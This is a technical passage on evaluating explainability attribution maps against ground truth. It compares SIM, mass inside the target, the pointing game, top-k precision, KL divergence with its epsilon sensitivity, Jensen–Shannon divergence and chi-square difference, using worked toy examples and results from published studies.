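SIM counts only the mass that two maps share at each pixel, so mass that blurring moves from an important pixel to an unimportant neighbour no longer adds to the score. Too little blur also lowers the score, because any mass above the ground truth's value at a pixel doesn't add to it. To score well, a map therefore has to match the ground truth's width as well as its position, which explains why SIM fell steeply when Bylinskii and colleagues varied the blur of a correctly centred prediction.

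The effect is large enough to change the ranking of the four example maps. The table uses the blur from the previous section, which moves a quarter of each pixel's mass to each side, except that the two end pixels keep the quarter that would otherwise leave the row.

| Map | SIM, no blur | SIM, attribution map blurred | SIM, both maps blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| Sharp | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
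| Flat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Shifted | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Blurring the attribution maps puts the sharp map ahead of the noisy one. It would also lower a perfect map's score from 1 to 0.75, so a method that found both important pixels would tie with one that found only one of them. Blurring the ground truth as well would restore the perfect map's score to 1, but it would double the flat map's score because the target would be wider. I would not read much into a difference in SIM between a smooth method and a speckled one unless it persists when the amount of blur changes.

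### Mass inside the target

If the ground truth is a mask, a researcher can ignore how the mass is spread over the marked pixels and measure only how much of it falls there. For a set $T$ of important pixels, the mass inside the target is

$$M(P,T)=\sum_{u\in T}P(u).$$

The sharp map scores 1.0, the noisy map 0.6, the flat map 0.2 and the shifted map 0. Only the sharp map's score differs from its SIM, and that difference changes which map ranks first.

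Several groups have proposed this quantity under different names. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, call it the energy-based pointing game and use bounding boxes as targets. *SS-CAM* (2020) adopts their measure and writes it as the mass inside the box divided by the mass inside plus the mass outside. The denominator is the map's total, so the result is $M$ whether or not the map sums to one. Arras and colleagues call the same ratio relevance mass accuracy, and Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, call it importance mass accuracy. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report importance mass error, which is one minus $M$.

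The definitions differ in how they handle negative scores. Arras and colleagues make every map non-negative before they score it, and Gjølbye and colleagues take absolute values inside the formula. Clark and colleagues use plain scores, which works only if none of them is negative. For the signed map in the previous section, plain scores give 6/4 = 1.5, which is impossible for a share. Absolute values give 0.75, and keeping only the positive scores gives 1.0. Two papers can therefore report different values for the same map and mask.

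A flat map's $M$ is $k/n$, the same baseline as for SIM, so it rises with the size of the target. Wang and colleagues limit this effect by excluding images in which the object fills more than half of the frame. On 500 of the remaining images, 63.7% of the mass of Score-CAM maps fell inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM, 41.3% for plain gradients and 36.3% for RISE, which averages many random occlusions. RISE maps tend to be close to flat, so the 36.3% may reflect the size of the boxes more than the method.

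Larger targets can also raise $M$ for reasons other than the baseline. Arras and colleagues found that the gradient method's average mass accuracy was 0.49 over all single targets but 0.82 over targets of more than 1,000 pixels. A flat map scores at most 0.12 on any of these targets, so the baseline explains only a small part of the rise. They set this size limit partly to exclude objects hidden behind others, and they conclude that the score also reflects the question's difficulty.

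### Why SIM never exceeds the mass inside the target

Suppose again that the ground truth spreads its mass evenly over $k$ pixels. It is zero outside the target, so only the target contributes to SIM:

$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_{u\in T}\min\!\left(P(u),\tfrac1k\right)\le\sum_{u\in T}P(u)=M.$$

The inequality holds because the smaller of two numbers is never greater than either. The two scores are equal exactly when no important pixel holds more than its even share of $1/k$. The noisy, flat and shifted maps meet this condition, but the sharp map has twice the even share on pixel 4.

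The difference between $M$ and SIM is the mass on important pixels in excess of their even share. This splits a map's total loss under SIM into two parts:

$$1-\mathrm{SIM}=(1-M)+(M-\mathrm{SIM}).$$

| Map | Loss under SIM | Mass outside the target | Excess mass on important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sharp | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shifted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

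When the target is large, excess mass on a few of its pixels can account for most of the loss in SIM. A map with all its mass on one important pixel has an $M$ of 1 for a target of any size, but its SIM is only $1/k$ for a target of $k$ pixels. The largest target used by Arras and colleagues has 2,040 pixels, which gives a SIM of about 0.0005. Reporting both $M$ and SIM shows whether a low SIM comes from mass outside the target or from too much mass on too few target pixels.

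### When an omission is not an error

Whether the excess should count against a map depends on what the ground truth marks. If a network uses only a heron's beak, a correct attribution map will leave most of the bird empty. SIM would penalize the explanation method for the empty pixels, but $M$ would not.

Clark and colleagues argue that a model's use of only some of the marked pixels "must be considered equally correct". For example, in their simplest images, one class has a T-shape near the top left and the other has an L-shape near the bottom right, so the absence of one shape is as informative as the presence of the other. The ground truth marks both places as important, but a network could classify every image using only one of them. A correct map for that network would have an $M$ of 1 and a SIM of no more than about 0.5. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude from the same argument that an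 evaluation should largely ignore false negatives. Arras and colleagues use it to criticise intersection over union, an older measure that thresholds the map and favours maps that cover the whole object.

The argument assumes that the mask contains everything the network could have used. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about an object's colour, which can only be answered by looking at the object. If the network had relied on other parts of the image for other kinds of question, the scores should have been clearly higher for colour questions. For the three best methods, they were at most 0.02 higher.

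The assumption can fail even when the rest of the image contains no information about the class. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example in which one input is a signal plus noise and the other is the noise alone. A model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second input from the first, so it uses both, although the second has no statistical connection to the answer. They count importance on such an input as a false positive because they want explanations to show which inputs are related to the answer. Someone who wants to know what the model computes would call that importance correct, and would have to include the second input in the target.

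An objection to one-sided scoring is that a map with a single bright dot on the object has an $M$ of 1, even if the network used the entire object. Lucky hits aren't a serious problem over many images, because a dot at a random position lands on the target with probability $k/n$ and so averages the same score as a flat map. But a method that reliably finds one relevant pixel and reveals nothing about the others would get a perfect average.

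Raising scores to a power, which increased the noisy map's mass inside the target in the previous section, also moves a map towards this extreme. For example, one variant of the noisy map has 0.35 on pixel 4, 0.25 on pixel 5 and 0.05 on each of the others. As the power increases, almost all the mass collects on pixel 4, and $M$ again approaches 1. SIM rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after squaring, but falls to 0.71 at the fourth power and approaches 0.5 as the power increases further.

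Some kinds of ground truth allow a compromise. In the planted images of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the label depends on the number of circles, squares and crosses. A network that computes this formula has to detect every object, but it may need only part of each one. One could sum the attribution mass on each object and compare those totals with the objects' weights. With one circle, one square and one cross, weighted 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, a map that puts all its mass on the circle would have an $M$ of 1 but an object-level SIM of only 0.55. A map that divides all its mass among the objects in proportion to their weights would score 1 on both, even if it marks only a few pixels on each.

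A gaze map doesn't directly define $M$, because a blurred gaze map can be above zero on nearly every pixel. If all of those pixels counted as the target, every attribution map would score close to 1. Thresholding the gaze map would solve this, but the score would then depend on the threshold.

### Scores that ignore magnitude

The rank accuracy of Arras and colleagues, also called top-k precision, uses only the order of the pixels. When $k$ is the number of pixels in the target, it equals the SIM of a simplified map that gives a mass of $1/k$ to each of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and none to the rest. Unlike $M$, it falls when the map omits important pixels, because each unimportant pixel among the top $k$ displaces an important one.

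The noisy map has a top-k precision of 1.0, since its two highest pixels are the right ones, and the shifted map has 0. The sharp map has one clear highest pixel, but the other nine tie at zero. Choosing the second pixel at random from those nine gives an average of 0.56, while taking the leftmost gives 0.5. In the flat map all ten pixels tie, and random choice gives an average of 0.2. Ties are common in maps that have many zeros or assign one score to a whole region, so the result can depend on how the software sorts equal values.

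Ignoring magnitude makes rank accuracy less sensitive to outliers. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy did, which they attribute to a few pixels with very high scores outside the target. Such pixels can account for most of a map's mass but occupy only a few of the top $k$ places. Reducing their influence is desirable if the high scores are accidental, but not if they are the method's main result.

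The pointing game uses even less of the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it to test whether a map for a named category picks out the right object in a crowded scene. A map scores 1 (a hit) if its highest pixel lies on an object of that category and 0 (a miss) otherwise, and the overall result is the proportion of hits. The test needs very little processing of the map, which makes it easier to compare maps of different kinds. A map's score is also the limit of $M$ as the map is raised to higher and higher powers, provided that it has a single highest pixel.

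Under the strict rule, the sharp and noisy maps are hits and the shifted map is a miss. In practice the rule is often looser. *There and Back Again* (2020) counts a peak within 15 pixels of the object as a hit, which expands a target 20 pixels square to almost six times its area. A margin of two pixels would make the shifted map a hit.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) objects that the pointing game measures only precision, and adds a form of recall. The modified test makes a map for each of the network's five most likely classes and lets the method reject a class if the map's peak is below a threshold. This tests whether a method can recognise that an object is absent, but not how much of an object the map covers, so it doesn't answer the complaint about one lucky pixel. *CAMERAS* (2021) objects that the game disregards precision, but uses the word to mean how tightly a map fits the object, which a single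 peak cannot show.

### How far the pointing game and its energy version disagree

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison of thirteen explanation methods on eight networks. They scored the pointing game against bounding boxes, where a random point is a hit 61% of the time, and the energy-based version against the exact outlines of the objects, where a flat map scores 0.18. Grad-CAM had a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game on three networks. Its energy scores on the same three were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, and no method had an energy score above 0.60 on any network.

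They conclude that Grad-CAM seemed dominant largely because of the bounding boxes, noting that VarGrad, a gradient method, ties or beats it on five of the eight networks under the energy version. But VarGrad already ties or beats Grad-CAM on four of the eight in the pointing game, so changing the measure only turned one VarGrad loss into a tie. The change did shrink Grad-CAM's lead. On Swin-B, for example, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 against VarGrad's 0.71 in the pointing game, and 0.51 against 0.39 under the energy version.

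The comparison also changes both the target and the measure. A peak in the corner of a box can miss the object, so switching to outlines alone would lower some pointing-game scores. Counting all of the mass instead of only the peak would lower many scores even with boxes. Nishankar and colleagues also take absolute values and apply min–max scaling before scoring, which can raise the energy scores. Their results therefore do not show how much of the drop comes from the measure.

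*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) separates the two by using the same pixel masks for all three measures. The results below are for a Vision Transformer on 565 test images. The Routing Game is the paper's own method, and its averaged version combines maps from 50 transformed copies of each image. KernelSHAP estimates the importance of image regions by occluding them in many combinations.

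| Method | Mass inside the mask | Pointing game | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 |
| Routing Game, averaged | 0.698 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.816 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.823 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.386 |

A different method scores best on each measure, although the target is the same throughout. KernelSHAP has the highest pointing-game score, 0.961, but places little more than half of its mass on the object. A method can therefore score high in the pointing game without large boxes.

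KernelSHAP leads partly because many pixels tie for its highest score. It divides each image into 80 regions and gives every pixel in a region the same score, so its peak is a patch of roughly 630 pixels. The map scores a hit if any of them lies inside the mask. When the hit depended on a single pixel drawn at random from the patch, KernelSHAP fell below the averaged Routing Game.

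## Kullback–Leibler divergence and the cost of zeros

SIM limits the cost of an omission. An important pixel that an attribution map leaves empty lowers the score by no more than the mass that the ground truth has there. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has no such limit, and a single empty pixel can make it infinite. It also runs in the opposite direction to SIM: 0 means that the two maps are identical, and larger values mean that they differ more. The KL divergence from a ground-truth map $Q$ to an attribution map $P$ is

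$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_u Q(u)\,\log\frac{Q(u)}{P(u)}.$$

The ratio compares the mass a pixel should have with the mass the attribution map gives it. Its logarithm is zero if the two are equal, positive if the map gives the pixel too little, and negative if it gives too much. The factor $Q(u)$ weights each pixel by its importance, so a pixel with no importance adds nothing to the sum. Mass on the background therefore matters only because it leaves less for the target. The sum is never negative, although individual terms can be.

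Because of the logarithm, the penalty depends on proportional changes in a pixel's mass. Halving the mass from 0.5 to 0.25 adds as much as halving it from 0.002 to 0.001, and the penalty keeps growing as the mass approaches zero.

The noisy map has 0.3 on each of the two important pixels, where the ground truth has 0.5. With natural logarithms, its KL divergence is 2 × 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. The flat map has 0.1 on each and scores log 5, or 1.61. The sharp map has twice the required mass on pixel 4, which contributes −0.35, but nothing on pixel 5, so its total is infinite. The shifted map misses both pixels and is also infinite. The flat map therefore scores better than the sharp map, even though the flat map contains no information about location and the sharp map found half of the target without any false positives. KL divergence also can't distinguish the sharp map from the shifted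 map.

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, explain KL divergence through log-loss. For a pixel drawn at random from the ground truth, the attribution map's log-loss is minus the logarithm of its mass there. KL divergence is the map's average log-loss minus that of the ground truth itself. If the map has zero mass at the pixel, the loss is infinite. This is reasonable for a gaze model that gave zero probability to an observed fixation, but a zero in an attribution map may come only from processing. Min–max scaling, for example, gives every map at least one zero, whatever the method computed.

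### What the score depends on

For a ground truth that lies entirely inside a target $T$, KL divergence splits into two parts. If $M$ is the attribution map's mass inside the target and $P_T$ is that inside portion, rescaled to sum to one, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\log M+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_T).$$

The first part depends only on how much of the map's mass falls inside the target, and the second only on how that mass is spread there. The noisy and flat maps spread their mass evenly inside the target, so their scores of 0.51 and 1.61 come entirely from the first part. The sharp map has an $M$ of 1, so its first part is zero, but its second part is infinite. Since neither part can be negative, $M$ is always at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. A score of 0.51, for example, means that at least 60% of the mass is inside the target.

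As with SIM, a raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the target covers $k$ of $n$ pixels evenly, a flat map scores $\log(n/k)$. For the single targets of Arras and colleagues, this is 6.0 for the smallest and 2.1 for the largest, so a score of 3 would be better than a flat map's for the smallest target but worse for the largest. KL divergence has no upper limit, so when Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used it to check their planted ground truth, they took the score of LIME with the fewest samples as their reference point. A flat map would have been simpler, because its score depends only on the ground truth.

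The score also depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives a score in bits, which is 1.44 times the natural-log score, so the noisy map scores 0.74 bits. Changing the base doesn't change the order of the maps, but scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same base.

### The two directions

Swapping the two maps in the formula gives a different measure:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_u P(u)\,\log\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}.$$

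The attribution map now weights each pixel's log ratio, so pixels where the map is zero add nothing. The divergence is infinite if the map assigns mass to any pixel where the ground truth is zero.

| Map | From ground truth to attribution map | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.51 | infinite |
| Flat | 1.61 | infinite |
| Sharp | infinite | 0.69 |
| Shifted | infinite | infinite |

The first direction penalizes a saliency map for missing parts of the target, and the reversed direction penalizes it for placing mass outside the target. The sharp map has an infinite divergence in the first direction but is the only map with a finite divergence in the reversed direction.

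Mass inside the target allows for a network that uses only part of an object, and it avoids two problems with the reversed KL divergence. Against an object mask, the reversed divergence is infinite if the map puts any mass on even one background pixel, as nearly every real attribution map does. It also penalizes gaps, although they don't make it infinite. On an even target of $k$ pixels, a map with all its mass on one pixel scores $\log k$, while one that covers the target evenly scores 0.

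Adding the KL divergences in the two directions gives a symmetric version. Bylinskii and colleagues consider it more appropriate when neither map is the reference, as when comparing two saliency maps or two observers. It would be infinite for all four example maps.

The order of the arguments doesn't reliably show which direction a paper used. Bylinskii and colleagues write the saliency map first, as KL(P, Q), although their formula multiplies the logarithm by the ground-truth values. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, compute the divergence in the same direction but write the human map first. The formula shows the direction, because the map whose values multiply the logarithm is the one whose mass the other map must cover.

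### Epsilon

Software can't average infinite scores in any useful way, so researchers add a small constant, epsilon. The usual formula, which Bylinskii and colleagues print, has it in two places:

$$\mathrm{KL}_\varepsilon=\sum_u Q(u)\,\log\!\left(\varepsilon+\frac{Q(u)}{P(u)+\varepsilon}\right).$$

The epsilon next to $P(u)$ prevents division by zero, and the other prevents taking the logarithm of zero at pixels where the ground truth is zero. Bylinskii and colleagues use an epsilon of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, a built-in MATLAB constant equal to the gap between 1 and the next larger number a computer can normally store.

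| Map | No epsilon | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Flat | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| Sharp | infinite | 17.3 | 10.8 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| Shifted | infinite | 35.4 | 22.3 | 3.91 | 2.31 |

At the smallest epsilon, the sharp map's divergence is more than ten times the flat map's, but at 0.05 the sharp map scores clearly better. The ranking reverses at an epsilon of about 0.013. The maps and the target stay the same, so epsilon alone determines which map ranks as the better explanation.

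If a share $z$ of the ground truth's mass lies on pixels that the attribution map leaves at zero, making a tiny epsilon ten times smaller adds about $2.3z$ to the score. The sharp map misses half of the mass, so its score rises by about 1.15 each time. In a large image, one pixel that the map leaves at zero and that holds a millionth of the ground truth's mass barely changes the score, although the exact formula would still give infinity. With epsilon in place, the score depends on both how much of the ground truth the zeros cover and the value the programmer chose for epsilon.

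An epsilon of 0.05 is far too large for a photograph, but 10⁻⁵ may be as well. Adding epsilon to each of $n$ pixels and dividing by the new total has the same effect as replacing part of the map with a flat one, and the flat part's share is

$$\lambda=\frac{n\varepsilon}{1+n\varepsilon}.$$

Adding an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ to every pixel of a normalized map and then renormalizing spreads 0.01% of the total mass evenly if the map has ten pixels, but two-thirds of it if the map is 448 by 448 (200,704 pixels). Two studies that use the same constant at different resolutions could therefore penalize zeros very differently.

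The formula with two epsilons skips the second division, so its results aren't quite KL divergences. At 0.05, a perfect map scores −0.04, whereas KL divergence is never negative. Wang and Vallejo avoid this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every pixel of both maps before dividing by the sums, but the effect then depends on the maps' raw scale. If a map's values average 0.1, the constant makes up about a billionth of its total, spread evenly over the pixels. Rescaling the same map from 0–1 to 0–255 would make that share 255 times smaller.

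Wang and Vallejo's results show why this might matter. Ten people looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and similar places. Four vision-language models, which take images and text as input, predicted where people would look. Each model returned 20 to 25 weighted points, which Wang and Vallejo blurred into a map. Google's Gemini Pro did best on three measures, including correlation with the gaze maps, where it scored 0.57 against 0.52 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on KL divergence, where lower is better, Gemini Pro came last of the four with 2.75 and GPT-4o came first with 1.77.

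Wang and Vallejo conclude that GPT-4o's map most closely matches the shape of human attention. But GPT-4o may lead because Gemini Pro's maps were more concentrated and left more of the places people looked at almost empty. If so, a larger constant would shrink that lead and might reverse it. The paper compares one of the other measures with its chance level but gives no chance level for KL divergence, so it's unclear whether any of the four models beat a flat map on it.

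*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* (September 2026) prints the formula for KL divergence with two epsilons, small constants that keep zeros in the maps from making the result infinite or undefined, but gives no value for them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't give one either in their 2023 paper on generating datasets. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) mention a regularisation constant below a formula that doesn't contain one. They also warn that KL divergence penalises very sparse maps. This affects their own comparison, because they score eight explanation methods against smooth, blurry maps from a second network, and a sparse map will be near zero over much of the area that such a reference marks as important.

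The missing value of epsilon can affect which method seems best. On silhouettes of artificial birds, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* reports that LIME has the best KL score of six methods, 1.22, but the worst SIM, 0.29. The plain gradient method has a KL score of 1.90 and a SIM of 0.38. LIME gives a whole region one score, so it probably leaves fewer zeros in the parts of the bird that matter. Without epsilon, a reader can't tell how much of LIME's lead comes from the number of zeros in the other methods' maps and how much from the size of the penalty that epsilon sets for each zero.

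### Deleted pixels and single observers

The 2016 test in which Bylinskii and colleagues deleted salient pixels from gaze maps also shows how severely KL divergence treats zeros.

| Map | KL divergence | Pearson correlation | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25% of salient pixels removed | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 50% removed | 5.64 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 75% removed | 8.18 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
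| Flat map | 2.09 | 0.00 | 6.35 |

Removing a quarter of the salient pixels from a gaze map made its KL divergence score worse than a flat map's. EMD at first moved only 2% of the way from a perfect score to the flat map's, because the holes were scattered and plenty of mass remained next to each one. Gradient maps often have the same texture, with high and near-zero scores side by side on the right object. KL divergence is likely to penalize them just as heavily, at least when the gaps are close to zero and the map is unblurred.

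The same paper scores several simple predictions of where people look:

| Prediction | KL divergence | Pearson correlation | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob in the centre of the image | 1.24 | 0.38 | 3.72 |
| Flat map | 2.09 | 0.00 | 6.35 |
| Gaze map from a different photograph | 6.12 | 0.20 | 4.59 |
| One observer's gaze map | 6.19 | 0.53 | 3.48 |

One person's gaze is the best of these predictions by correlation and EMD but the worst by KL divergence, slightly worse than the gaze map from an unrelated photograph. Each observer made only about four to six fixations in the two seconds an image was on screen, and so missed places where others looked.

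The blur around those fixations does little to prevent values at or near zero. In theory a Gaussian blur never reaches zero, but at 8.5 standard deviations it falls to epsilon times its peak. With the blur that Bylinskii and colleagues use, this is about 300 pixels from a fixation, in images up to 1,024 pixels wide. In an 8-bit image, the tail becomes exactly zero after about 120 pixels. Bylinskii and colleagues therefore recommend uncompressed files, and suggest storing the logarithm of each probability to preserve the small values.

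KL divergence's sensitivity to zeros also changed the ranking of gaze models on Bylinskii and colleagues' benchmark. SIM, EMD, Pearson correlation and two other measures ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. KL divergence and information gain, a closely related measure, agreed with each other but much less with the rest. Bylinskii and colleagues attribute this to models predicting zero at places where people looked. They also observed that newer models differed less in blur and scale, so the disagreement in 2016 partly reflects models that were not designed to output probability distributions.

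### Two calculations with one name

Older results need a further check because gaze researchers have used "KL divergence" for two different calculations, which Kümmerer and colleagues call image-based and fixation-based. The image-based version, described so far, compares two maps pixel by pixel. The fixation-based version makes one histogram of the saliency values at pixels where people looked and another of the values at pixels where they didn't, then computes the divergence between the two histograms. Higher scores are better for this version, since a good map should have different values in the two places.

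Of the 18 papers that Kümmerer and colleagues list, 11 used the fixation-based version, six used the image-based version, and one used both. They put Riche and colleagues in the image-based group.

A serious flaw of the fixation-based version is that it shows that the values differ but not which are higher. Inverting a map's brightness, so that the brightest pixels become the darkest, leaves the score unchanged. Kümmerer and colleagues sort a map's values into bins and shuffle which brightness goes with which bin, which completely changes the picture without changing the score.

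Suppose pixels 4 and 5 in the row of ten are fixated. The flat map has the same value everywhere and scores 0. The shifted map is zero at both fixated pixels and at six of the other eight, so the divergence between the two histograms is log(1/0.75), or 0.29. It scores higher than the flat map because its values at the fixated pixels differ from those at the other pixels, even though they are lower on average.

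Researchers adopted this version because comparing histograms seemed to let them use information theory without treating the saliency map as a distribution. Many saliency maps had no meaningful scale beyond the order of their values, and the ROC area, then the main measure, uses only that order. However, the histogram result depends on the bin width, and with narrow enough bins every map scores the same. There is little reason to use this version for attribution maps. A paper that mentions bins, or treats a higher KL divergence as better, is probably reporting this version.

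### When a zero should be expensive

Bylinskii and colleagues recommend KL divergence for detection tasks such as surveillance, where missing a target is the more serious mistake. Omissions are also the more serious mistake in some uses of explanations. An auditor might use an attribution map to check that a network does not rely on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A false zero on the label could hide that reliance, whereas stray mass elsewhere would only take a little time to check. KL divergence suits this use because it penalizes omissions severely, provided that the ground truth marks pixels the network depends on.

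Object masks usually include pixels the network doesn't use. If a network uses only a heron's beak, the correct saliency map is zero on the rest of the bird, so its KL divergence from a mask of the whole bird is infinite. A flat map would therefore score better than the correct one. SIM has the same bias, but its values lie between 0 and 1, so one correct map can't outweigh a hundred others in an average.

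KL divergence is better suited to planted ground truth, especially if the comparison is between objects instead of pixels. In the earlier example of a circle, a square and a cross, weighted 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, a map that splits its mass equally among them has an object-level KL divergence of 0.11. A map that omits the cross has an infinite divergence. Such a heavy penalty is easier to defend if the network needs the cross to compute its answer.

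### Mixing and blurring

Researchers who want a finite penalty can choose it openly by mixing in a flat map:

$$P_\lambda(u)=(1-\lambda)\,P(u)+\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

Mixing in the flat map with weight $\lambda$ gives each of the $n$ pixels a probability of at least $\lambda/n$, so no map can score worse than the flat map by more than $\log(1/\lambda)$, or 2.3 when $\lambda$ is 10%. Adding an epsilon has nearly the same effect, but $\lambda$ means the same thing at every resolution and lets readers see how much of the scored map came from the method.

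Blurring the attribution map also fills in zeros, though only near existing mass. The last column uses the same blur as the earlier sections.

| Map | Untreated | 10% flat map mixed in | 20% mixed in | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Flat | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Sharp | infinite | 1.66 | 1.36 | 0.35 |
| Shifted | infinite | 3.91 | 3.22 | infinite |

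The sharp map scores better than the flat map once the flat component makes up more than 11% of the mixture. Blurring the sharp map makes it score better than the noisy map too, because the pixel it missed is next to the one it marked. The shifted map's divergence is still infinite after blurring, because its mass reaches pixel 5 but not pixel 4. A second blur would reduce the divergence to 1.97.

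Blurring reduces the penalty for near misses more than for distant ones, so it suits a ground truth with uncertain edges, such as a gaze map. Mixing in a uniform distribution treats both kinds of miss alike, which makes more sense if the zeros come from processing steps unrelated to location.

Blurring only the ground truth makes the penalty for zeros harsher. It spreads importance to pixels 3 and 6, where a map identical to the original ground truth is zero, so that map's score goes from 0 to infinity. Gaze maps are already blurred, so KL divergence, like SIM, puts explanation methods with crisp edges at a disadvantage.

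Kümmerer and colleagues fitted the treatment to each gaze model instead of using a fixed one. They adjusted the blur, the preference for the centre of the image and the non-decreasing curve that converts saliency values into probabilities. Different measures had ranked the models inconsistently, but after the fitting they all agreed closely with log-likelihood, the measure Kümmerer and colleagues recommend. For explanation methods, such fitting would show how much information about the target a map contains when it is read in the best way. Users don't have the ground truth needed to find that reading, so applying the same fixed $\lambda$ or blur to every method gives a fairer picture of the maps they see.

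## Jensen–Shannon and chi-square: bounded pixel-by-pixel measures

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinite scores of KL divergence, without needing an epsilon, by comparing each map with the average of the two:

$$A(u)=\tfrac12\big(P(u)+Q(u)\big),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,A).$$

The average $A = (P+Q)/2$ is positive wherever either map is, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence never divides a positive value by zero. At every pixel, $A$ is also at least half of each map, so the ratios $P/A$ and $Q/A$ cannot exceed 2. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence therefore ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that are never both positive at the same pixel. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change the result.

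For the sharp map, the average has 0.75 on pixel 4 and 0.25 on pixel 5. Pixel 5, which the map leaves empty, adds half of its missing mass, or 0.25 bits, and the excess on pixel 4 adds 0.06 bits. The total is 0.31 bits, whereas the KL divergence was infinite.

dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a page from the documentation of a Python library for information theory, explains the measure with two urns of coloured balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, and the divergence is the amount of information that the ball's colour gives about which urn it came from. Here the urns are the two maps and the colours are the pixels. A choice between two equally likely urns involves one bit of uncertainty, so the divergence cannot exceed one bit. The shifted map reaches that limit, because every pixel drawn reveals which map it came from.

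### Divergence or distance, bits or nats

Changing the base of the logarithm or taking the square root changes the JS value, but not the order of the maps for a single image. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats and the maximum is log 2, or about 0.69. Taking the square root gives the JS distance.

| Map | Divergence, bits | Divergence, nats | Distance, base 2 | Distance, natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
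| Noisy | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sharp | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flat | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Shifted | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a distance in the mathematical sense, so going from one map to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The divergence itself lacks this property. For example, the sharp map, with all its mass on pixel 4, and its mirror image, with all its mass on pixel 5, are 1 bit apart. Each is only 0.31 bits from the ground truth, so going through the ground truth gives a total of 0.62 bits. With square roots, that total is 1.12 and the direct distance is 1.

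Some software returns the divergence and some returns the distance. The Python library SciPy returns the distance and uses natural logarithms unless the user sets another base. An example in its documentation compares (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5), which is the sharp map's case, and gets 0.4645. According to a user's report on GitHub, one R package returns the divergence under the name "distance".

Many papers subtract the result from one to get a similarity, and the lowest possible score then depends on both choices. *Uniss-FGD* (Ruiu, Fadda and colleagues, 2024) compares human gaze on faces with the attention maps of a Vision Transformer. Its printed formula is one minus the divergence, with natural logarithms, so two maps with no overlap would score 0.31, whereas with base 2 they would score 0.

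"JS divergence" can also refer to a different calculation. In *Challenging the Black Box*, Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify nine kinds of wood from microscope images, and wood anatomists marked the key features in 270 of the images. The maps being compared have values from 0 to 1 but do not sum to one. Nieradzik and colleagues treat each value as the probability that the pixel is important, calculate the JS divergence between the two maps' probabilities at each pixel, and average over the image.

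Maps score better under this version when they agree with the ground truth on unimportant pixels. If each of the four example maps is divided by its highest value, the noisy map scores 0.07, the sharp map 0.10, the shifted map 0.40 and the flat map 0.80, where lower is better. The shifted map scores better than the flat one because it agrees with the ground truth on six unimportant pixels. Grad-CAM came closest to the anatomists' marks by this measure, but the plain gradient method came closest by correlation, although its correlation was below 0.30.

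### Chi-square difference

Chi-square difference squares the gap between the two maps at each pixel and divides it by their sum:

$$D(P,Q)=\sum_u\frac{(P(u)-Q(u))^2}{P(u)+Q(u)}.$$

A pixel adds nothing to $D$ if it is zero in both maps, and if it is zero in only one, it adds the other map's mass at that pixel. $D$ therefore runs from 0 for identical maps to 2 for maps with no overlap. The noisy map scores 0.50, the sharp map 0.67, the flat map 1.33 and the shifted map 2. Chi-square similarity is $1-D$, which runs from 1 to −1. Some mathematical papers halve $D$ or call it triangular discrimination.

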